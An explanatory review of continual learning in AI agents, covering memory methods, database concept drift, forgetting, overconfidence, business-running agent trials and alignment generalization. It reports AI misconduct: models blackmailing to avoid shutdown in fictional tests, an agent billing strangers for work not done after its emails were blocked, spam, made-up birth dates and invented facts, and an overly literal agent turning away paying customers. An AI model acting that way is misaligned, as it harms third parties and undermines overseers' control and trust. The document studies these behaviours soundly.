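The best system, which kept its full history, captured about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is also true of notes with Sonnet 4.6.

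Mem0 is an exception. With GPT-5.4, it tied with full history in the paper and beat it on the leaderboard, at the same cost. The paper's margins of error are about 6 points for Mem0 and 9 for full history, so the two are probably too close to rank. Nobody tested Mem0 with Sonnet 4.6, the model that benefited most from its history. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes than with full history, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the memory method.

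Keeping the full history also has an advantage here that it would lose in a long deployment. The sequences run to tens of problems, or 120 for poker, so much of the record fits in a modern context window. An agent that had worked in a company for a year couldn't fit its whole history in one.

Keeping lessons from earlier tasks can make a model do worse than starting fresh. In the poker sequence, Sonnet 4.6 would have won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets, and the usual unit for winnings) if it had started fresh on each of the 120 hands. It won only 115 with a notepad, and 340 with its full history. The opponent's policy changed four times during the sequence, so one likely explanation is that the notes described how to beat a policy the opponent no longer used.

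Learning was clearest in the radio and furniture sequences. The top system learned little about poker or the two code repositories, and hardly anything from the survival studies. Specialists had confirmed that the survival data contained a learnable pattern, but no system found it. The agents seem to have followed misleading correlations within individual studies instead.

### A database that changes halfway

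Experience can also go out of date. Concept drift is a change in the environment that makes some earlier lessons false, and the database sequence has a severe case of it. After question 20, the owners of the fictional database migrate it to a new format, which changes four things:

- Electronics gets a new price column, prc_v2, with updated prices. The old column stays.
- Office products get a new text column for verified purchases, but only 70% of its rows contain anything.
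- The column that held the date of each musical instrument review gives way to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear.
- The table of musical instrument attributes gets a new name ending in "_legacy" and loses some rows. A new table takes over its role.

If the agent uses an old query, only the renamed table is sure to produce an error message. The old price query still runs and returns an old price. An agent that counts reviews by year from the old dates will miss about 30% of them without any sign of a problem.

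No simple rule covers all four changes. The agent should switch to the new column for prices, but the new column for verified purchases is incomplete, so an agent that had learned to always prefer newer columns would undercount those purchases.

An agent that learned the first half thoroughly is in some ways worse off than one that didn't, because it no longer looks at the tables before answering. A second query lowers the reward for a correct answer only from 0.93 to 0.87, while a wrong answer earns nothing. If one extra query is enough to find and fix a stale fact, checking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the fact has changed is more than about 7%. After a single unexplained wrong answer, the chance is surely higher than that.

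The systems often didn't draw this conclusion. Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which the systems held rigidly to early beliefs, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The published totals cover all 40 questions, so they don't show how much of the lost reward came after the migration.

The Bayesian account suggests why updating is hard. By question 21, the context may contain a dozen successful queries on the old price column. If a model's rules all assume that the database stays the same, one wrong answer is weak evidence against so many successes, and the model will attribute the error to something else. To respond well, it needs to have given some weight beforehand to the possibility that the database would change, as people who work with company databases learn early to do.

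### Stability and plasticity

A system that learns continually has to keep old lessons that are still useful (stability) and take in new ones (plasticity). These goals compete, because an agent that abandons a belief after one bad result will adapt quickly to a migration but will also discard good lessons whenever it has bad luck.

Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain between the two. Each sequence consists of stretches with different conditions, such as the database before and after its migration. On the first problem of a new stretch, the agent has only its older experience to go on, so they count any gain there as stability. On the remaining problems it has had some feedback from the new conditions, and they count that gain as plasticity. Each part is weighted by its share of the problems:

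total gain = (share of first problems × gain on them) + (share of later problems × gain on them)

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the most stable system. Full history and Claude Code got more of their gain from plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The measure of stability is based on very little data. The database sequence has only two first problems, and the agent has no experience to use on question 1, so that sequence's figure depends entirely on question 21. Averaging over five runs and six sequences helps, but small differences between systems are probably not meaningful.

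Two failures from the paper show more clearly what goes wrong. In the furniture sequence, an agent scored 0.945 and decided, among other things, that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. Its next forecast was almost flat, at about 230 a year for five years. When that scored 0.936, the agent decided it had underestimated sales, and its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years. The score covered 75 separate predictions and had fallen by less than 0.01, so it contained almost no information about the bed. The agent let two scores override years of sales data from New York.

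The second agent had the opposite problem. In earlier survival studies it had seen family history, a protein ratio and several cognitive tests. The fifteenth study had no such columns, but 28 of the 36 patient groups that the agent had to assess depended on variables of this kind. The agent decided that those 28 groups belonged to another study's format and gave them all the same estimate, which scored almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues class this as a failure of plasticity, although it looks at least as much like a failure to use old knowledge.

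Researchers first studied the conflict between stability and plasticity in networks whose weights change, where new training overwrites what the network learned before. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that keeping memories outside the weights moves this conflict without resolving it. That seems right, since the survival agent had lost nothing from its record but still didn't use the lesson on the problem where it was needed.

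### Newer models

The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody knows what gain current models would achieve. Other tests include newer models, but their results are mixed on whether stronger models benefit more from experience.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had agents build prediction models for series of related datasets, with 30 minutes for each. They compared agents that kept their whole session and files with agents that started fresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents' best solutions were on average 24.0 points better (out of 100). By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

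| Model | Average lead over the whole 30 minutes | Lead in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Much of the early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner. An agent scored zero until it did so, and Kimi K3 got there 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the waiting time and the quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage. Experience had given the agents a head start but had not made them better at improving a solution they already had.

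Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the other models when starting fresh, and experience did not improve their final results. They may have had less to learn from it. Apart from repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, each result comes from a single pair of runs, so differences of about a point in the last column are not meaningful. The head start from experience is still useful when time is short. In one series of datasets, Qin and colleagues varied the time limit from 15 minutes to an hour and found that experience improved the final result less as the limit grew.

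The newest models may learn more from practice than earlier ones. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, based on a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If earlier models hardly improved at the same game, then new training has made models better at learning from their own practice, as it did within the games of ARC-AGI-3. The best gain on Continual Learning Bench, 25.4%, probably understates what current systems could do.

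Results on realistic office work are harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 jobs, written by specialists in fields from finance to chip design. Each job has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. With fixed weights and one chance to revise after feedback, the best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels. But the test has no runs in which the agent starts fresh, so the score combines what the agent learned with what it could already do. Six models that ran in two competing harnesses averaged 28% in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

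### What is worth keeping

Whether memory helps depends first on whether the tasks have anything in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions with sequences that offer no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly when reuse was possible by design, but without that guarantee memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, likewise reports that working through the subtasks in order generally helps, though the benefit varies greatly between models and fields.

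A memory can also help for reasons that have little to do with its content. In a second experiment by Qin and colleagues, agents started fresh each time but received cards that agents had written after earlier experiments. Some got cards from related tasks, some from unrelated tasks, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the related ones did. Perhaps any careful account of past experiments encourages an agent to work more carefully. Very specific cards sometimes did harm, and in one case led Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker type of prediction model.

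*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test that makes it easy to measure how much a memory helps. An agent solves a small grid puzzle, which later comes back with a new input, so the agent can reuse the rule but not the answer. Each wrong attempt and each demonstration uses up part of a budget. Hermes-Agent, running GPT-6 Luna, loaded its saved files on nearly all of the 175 returns, but the files saved almost none of the budget because they contained general advice.

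On the 46 returns where the files did name the puzzle, the agent solved only 52%, compared with 81% on the others. The specific notes may not have caused this gap, because the agent may have written more about the puzzles it found hardest. When the researchers told the harnesses to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved. A program is useful to keep because the agent can run it on the new demonstration and see at once whether it still works.

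The collection as a whole needs checking too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) tested methods that repeatedly improve an agent and found that the gains built up only when the process also checked that earlier abilities had not got worse. Few people will think to run this check on an agent with a notebook, which would mean rerunning some old questions after each major revision.

### Changing the weights instead

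All these methods require the model to reread its lessons every time it uses them. The alternative is to train the model on them. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context and requires no extra computation to read, but it is harder to inspect and remove.

Test-time training gave early evidence that small updates to a model's weights can greatly improve its accuracy. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the static ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they made extra practice problems from its own examples, for instance by rotating and flipping the grids, and briefly trained a model with 8 billion weights on them before it answered. The model solved 53% of a public set of puzzles, and the method raised accuracy up to sixfold over ordinary fine-tuned models.

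The method required a short training run for every puzzle. Because each update served a single puzzle, there was little risk of damaging older abilities, and discarding an update was enough to undo it. But the method also kept nothing for the next puzzle. *Continual Learning Exam* says that test-time training contributes to continual learning only when the system retains the useful changes.

Fine-tuning does retain lessons, but a model may learn less from a text by training on it than by reading it in its prompt. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same new information in both ways and tested what they could infer from it. In-context learning generally produced more flexible inferences. For example, a model trained on the sentence "g2 holds electronics" might fail when asked which table electronics are in, though it could answer easily with the sentence in its prompt. Fine-tuning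 did better on such reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge. It also improved when the researchers had a model write out such inferences and added them to the training text, which takes more computing, but only once.

A middle course is to put lessons in a small set of extra weights. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, survey dozens of such methods. A common one is an adapter, which leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

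new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter contains about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

The amount of computation needed depends on when the system creates the adapter. Training one in advance takes a lot of compute, but using it afterwards takes little. Some systems have a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter in a single pass, which takes less compute than training and works during deployment. Huang and colleagues give only rough categories of compute use, because the original papers rarely report comparable figures.

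Removing one lesson from an adapter that holds many is much harder than removing the adapter. The reason is the same one that makes networks forget, and a toy memory of two numbers is enough to illustrate it. Suppose two numbers also identify each question, and the memory answers by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. To store the answer 10 for the question (1, 0), set the memory to (10, 0). Now teach it the answer 20 for a somewhat similar question, (0.6, 0.8). It currently answers 6, which is 14 too low. A standard method called the delta rule adds 14 times the question to the memory:

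(10 + 14 × 0.6, 0 + 14 × 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2)

The memory now returns the correct answer to the second question, but its answer to the first has changed from 10 to 18.4 because the two questions overlap and share the same numbers. If the second question had been (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the first, the first answer would have stayed at 10.

When this happens on a large scale and a network loses much of what it could do before, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, a problem they have known about since 1989. Huang and colleagues report that the damage grows with the number of updates, and that methods for protecting old lessons slow the damage but don't stop it. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, introduces a separate "sleep" phase in which a model can integrate new facts and improve its reasoning while limiting catastrophic forgetting. This phase needs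 its own computing time, and a bad lesson it writes into the weights is presumably as hard to remove as any other change to them.

| Method | Room for lessons | Computing | Forgetting | Undoing one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Limited by the context | The model processes it again at every step | None until the context is full | Delete the passage |
| Stored text, with search | Almost unlimited | A search, plus reading what it finds | The search can miss a lesson | Edit or delete the entry |
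| Test-time training, update discarded | One task | A short training run for each task | Little risk, but nothing carries over | Discard the update |
| Adapter | Limited by its size | Moderate or high to create, low to use | New lessons can overwrite old ones | Hard, though removing the whole adapter is easy |
| Fine-tuning the main weights | Large | High to train, nothing extra to use | Can damage unrelated abilities | Hard, short of restoring an older copy |

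Huang and colleagues still recommend text for tasks that need exact quotation, a record of sources, or selective deletion. Deletion matters for harmful lessons as well as outdated ones. After the database migration, someone can correct a note about the price column by changing one line. If the agent had been trained on the note, nobody could find the outdated information by reading the weights, and a wrong price might be the only sign of it.

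Weights make more sense for lessons that an agent needs thousands of times and that seldom change, such as the conventions of a company's in-house programming language. Huang and colleagues would like future systems to decide which lessons to keep as text and which to put in the weights. To do this well, a system would have to predict which facts will last. At question 20, nothing in the database distinguished the price column, which was about to go out of date, from the columns that would stay the same.

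## How deployed systems fail in conditions they were not trained for

When a company changes its database without warning, an agent that works on it has to detect the change, find out what it was, avoid doing damage in the meantime, and ask a person if it can't find out. Failing to detect the change is usually the worst failure, because the agent then has no reason to investigate, take care or ask. It is also the hardest failure for a user to spot.

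### Noticing that something is new

A language model's fluency comes from its familiarity with language, so it stays fluent when the subject is unfamiliar. It will describe a price trend just as confidently when it has misread the unit. People often hesitate when they don't know a subject well, but a model writes hesitantly when its training makes hesitant wording likely, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is right.

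Training can weaken that connection further. Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In 2025 Kalai and colleagues argued that models therefore learn to guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

A learner can also become confident in a wrong rule when it never considers the true one, because the Bayesian formula only compares the rules under consideration, and their weights always add up to one. Suppose a learner considers only y = 2x and y = 3x and thinks them equally likely, but the true rule is y = x². The outputs again contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. After the points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16), the squared errors add up to 74 for the first rule and 24 for the second. The points are therefore e^(50/2), or about 72 billion, times more probable under y = 3x, so the learner is practically certain of that rule. At x =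 5 it predicts 15, but the right answer is 25.

To detect the problem, the learner has to check how well its best rule fits in absolute terms. With four points and this much noise, the true rule's squared errors would add up to 4 on average, and to 24 or more in only about one in 12,500 cases. The evidence that something is missing is therefore very strong, but a learner that only compares its rules with one another won't detect it.

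An agent can make a similar check by predicting the result of each step and tracking how often it is wrong, as GPT-6 Astra did with a program in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This works only where the agent can make a definite prediction. For example, it can estimate the price of a cable well enough that it should flag a price of 2000, but it can't estimate the number of reviews in a given year well enough to flag a count that is 30% too low.

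### What models know about their own limits

Several studies have tested whether models can tell when a task is beyond them. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models descriptions of command-line tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before they started. Every model was overconfident. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38. On a harder set, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps widened to 15 and 41 points.

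Some small models barely estimate their chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in a text simulation of household chores. In a 64-task trial, the agent put its chance of success at exactly 0.50 at the start of every task. In the main test, it succeeded about 20% of the time.

The agent's confidence became more informative as an attempt went on. Confidence at a random step from a successful attempt was higher than at a random step from a failed one about 78% of the time. However, a rule based only on the number of steps taken can do as well, because failed attempts tend to run longer. A late warning is also of limited use if the agent has already acted.

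*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence does not reliably indicate when the model should abandon a line of reasoning. Intervening from outside the model, however, sometimes interrupts reasoning that was going well.

Most of the named models in these tests are small, and GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident in *Blind Spots*, so the best current models may judge themselves more accurately. But even a 13-point error is large for an agent that has to decide whether to ask for help.

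### Easy questions and average scores

Models can also fail at tasks within their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

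The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, which explains part of the drop. All five scored 100% when a single success was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't apply them every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

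These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam also doesn't test unfamiliar rules, but it is relevant because unfamiliar conditions often begin as small variations on familiar ones, and because someone who tries an agent once on each kind of job will see something like the 97% rather than the 86%.

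An average score is misleading in another way when unfamiliar cases are rare in the test. Suppose a system handles 99% of familiar cases correctly and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and 5% of the test cases are unfamiliar. Its score is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%

The system's overall score looks excellent, but about two thirds of its errors come from the 5% of cases that are unfamiliar, which it answers correctly only 60% of the time. If the company then enters a new market and half its cases become unfamiliar, overall accuracy falls to just under 80%, even though the system has not changed.

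### Agents that run businesses

Running a small business takes mostly ordinary skills, but it also involves situations nobody planned for. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. It passed up $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

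Few of these failures happened because the situation was new. Charging more than an item costs is a familiar idea in business, but Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up their cost. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too ready to grant discounts. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

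One episode is harder to classify. On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Claudius's notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and an agent that relies on its notes would treat such a meeting as fact.

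The second phase used newer models and better tools, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The newer models also helped, but if this procedure fixed much of the problem, the earlier failures probably weren't due to unfamiliar situations.

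The onion contract was a better example of a novel situation. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were both ready to go ahead. Neither noticed that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. The chief executive canceled the plan after another employee pointed this out. The law is a well-known oddity, so it was very likely in the models' training data, but they failed to recognize that an order for groceries had become a futures contract.

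Claudius also mishandled a report of shoplifting. It tried to hire the employee who made the report as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

Some failures that look like confusion in a new situation are failures of memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a café in Stockholm where a Gemini agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. Andon Labs, which set up the test, thinks the agent forgot each order once the record dropped out of its context. This would explain repeat orders, but not why the agent ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

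Other failures involved misconduct. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven agents got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. One agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to a payment company's invoicing system and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, though Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The agent's resourcefulness in getting around an unexpected obstacle made its conduct worse.

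The most recent test used stronger models and stricter rules. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs gave each of three models $1,000 for each of five businesses and left them to run the businesses on their own for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
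|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of computing. Businesses that sold more did not always lose less. A Fable business that printed funeral programs made two sales and had the largest loss, $503.

A loss after three days is weak evidence that a business was badly run, because most new businesses pay for advertising before they earn much, and no human teams took part for comparison. Better evidence is that Fable turned only 1.7% of clicks into purchases, when Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses that people run.

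Astra probably failed mostly because the delivery rule was new to it. It read the rule so literally that it turned away customers who wanted to pay. It also asked for human help 21 times in a test that offered none. Neon was the most independent of the three, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Astra ranked first by profit because it did almost nothing. Such caution loses little money over 77 hours but would ruin a real company, and Neon's independence would eventually get one into legal trouble.

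### When abilities carry over and aims do not

The onion contract was a failure of competence, which a person could correct with one message. What researchers call goal misgeneralization is more dangerous. The system's abilities carry over to new conditions but the aims its developers intended do not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal.

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before.

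"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. Similarly, a click in ka59 doesn't help choose between theories if it has the same result under all of them. For an office agent, "report the results accurately" and "write a report that the manager approves" lead to the same behavior as long as the manager can check the results. They can lead to different behavior when the work is too unfamiliar for the manager to judge.

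A system's aims may carry over to new conditions less well than its abilities, because it gets less feedback when its aims are wrong. A robot that misunderstands how a door opens will fail to open it and can learn from the failure, but if it opens the wrong door, it gets no correction unless a person notices.

The fake invoices aren't a clear example of goal misgeneralization, because the experimenters gave the instruction to make as much money as possible. People outside the developer also can't tell whether good conduct failed to carry over from training, because they don't know whether Qwen's training taught it not to bill strangers.

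### How far alignment training generalizes

Anthropic has reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, but in the tests the model had tools and acted on its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

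They then trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
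| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the best of the other methods with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though it looked much less like the tests. There, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

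The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on scenarios like the tests improved audit results only a little, so a good test score after such training is hard to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this kind of training and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

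Other unfamiliar-looking material also helped. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training helped a little, even though the model didn't need the tools. Goddard and colleagues found something similar with small models and linear functions, where the range of training determined whether the models worked outside it. But variety doesn't fully explain the results, because reasoning about ethics made a large difference even when the scenarios stayed the same.

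Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

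Results outside Anthropic also vary. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's conduct across several tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including in areas the training had left out. They found a much weaker effect on two other models, perhaps because the training data they used weren't good enough to improve newer models that already behaved fairly well.

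Good conduct can evidently carry over to situations very different from training, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Asking the model doesn't help much. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behavior in nine tests, such as whether they would misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well, at 0.28. The largest models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

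### What deployers can do

A company that deploys an agent therefore needs precautions that still work when the agent notices nothing and describes itself wrongly.

Staged release, in which an agent starts with a few customers or a few kinds of work, limits the damage from undiscovered problems. But a stage can easily end too early. If an agent completes 300 jobs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of similar jobs. But if one job in 200 is of some unusual type, there is a 22% chance that the 300 jobs included none of that type. It makes sense to expand by type of work as well as by number of customers, and to restart the staged release for each new type.

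Before release, developers can test an agent by deliberately changing the conditions it works in. The database migration in Continual Learning Bench is a good model because it combined a change that causes an error with changes that make answers wrong without raising one. A company could do the same to a copy of its database and count how many wrong answers the agent gives before it detects the changes. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes how Andon Labs turns copies of its real deployments into simulations so that it can repeat a test under realistic conditions. Such tests cover only changes that somebody thought of.

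Limits on irreversible actions can work even when nobody foresaw the situation. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so a person had to check every purchase. According to Fortune (2026), an Andon Labs agent hired two workers at a shop in San Francisco, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. A bad decision by the agent therefore can't cost them their wages. An agent that answers questions about a database rarely needs permission to change it, and one that has to delete records can move them to a folder that a person empties a month later.

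The remaining precaution is to hand difficult cases to people. If a person's check costs $5 and a mistake costs $40, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 5/40, or 12.5%. An agent that puts the chance at 10% will go ahead without a check. If it is as overconfident as GLM-5.2 was on the easier tasks, the real chance is 23%, and going ahead costs $9.20 on average. Subtracting 13 points from the agent's confidence in each case would help with familiar work, but the models in *Blind Spots* became more overconfident as tasks got harder. A safer approach is to base the handover on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a table whose columns have changed since last week, a customer from a new country, or any contract with a date in the future.

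A second agent is a weak substitute for a person if it runs on the same model. The agent acting as Claudius's chief executive was meant partly to stop it giving money away, and discounts did fall by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds, and supported the onion contract as strongly as Claudius did. An agent's written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable check, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example.

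Handing a case to a person works only if that person has the time and knowledge to see what is unusual about it. Neither agent asked anyone about the onions, and the deal fell through because an employee who knew the law happened to step in.

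## Abilities gained from context that developers did not intend

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or making a biological weapon. But the result depends on the context the testers supplied. After release, users add documents, tools and records of earlier work, and the model can learn from all of them, as the database agent learned from its notes.

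Let S(w, c) be how well a model with weights w does a task when its context is c, including whatever its tools return. A test before release measures S(w, c_test). For safety, the important number is the best result that anyone could get from the same weights by changing the context:

max S(w, c) over all contexts c ≥ S(w, c_test)

A low test score can't by itself rule out an ability, whatever the model or test. The disagreement is over how much tests understate what models can do. A test before release is still a good guide if realistic documents and tools add two points to the score, but not if they add thirty.

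### Supplied, discovered and latent abilities

A model can gain an ability when somebody supplies knowledge it lacked, for example in a manual. A system can also discover a method by trial and error and save it for next time. In other cases, the model already had the ability but needed better tools or memory to use it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Abilities that come from supplied knowledge are limited by which documents exist and who can get them. Abilities that a system discovers for itself depend on clear feedback, which is easier to get from software than from a chemical process the system can't observe. A latent ability is already in the weights, so testers who work hard enough with good tools have a fair chance of finding it before release.

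Removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes the model rely more on knowledge it is given or discovers. Removing that material does little to stop the model from combining its remaining harmless skills into a dangerous ability.

### Skill files

The most common way to give an agent know-how is a skill file, a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts, templates and worked examples. The harness lets the agent open these materials when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million skill files in public collections.

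Researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skill files written by people. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. The files covered a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer to the test task. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

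With skill files, some weaker models outperformed stronger models that didn't have them. In the same harness, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of the tasks with the files, while GPT-5.5 passed 51.5% without them. The harness mattered too. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33.8% without files in one harness and 60.8% with files in another, so testing only the first setup would have underestimated what the same weights could do by 27 percentage points.

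Natural science gained most, at 28.8 points, and mathematics least, at 9.7. Cybersecurity rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, though with only seven tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most in fields that pretraining covered thinly. If so, a developer who filters a subject out of the training data may make it one of the subjects where a good skill file helps most. The file could also help less, because a model that knows too little about the subject may not be able to follow the instructions.

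Agents were much worse at writing such files for themselves. On the three combinations Li and colleagues tested, self-written files lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no files at all. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing them, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment work, also found that self-written skills usually didn't help. Its agents had only 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem, and the paper suggests that skills might help more if agents could test and correct them over many attempts.

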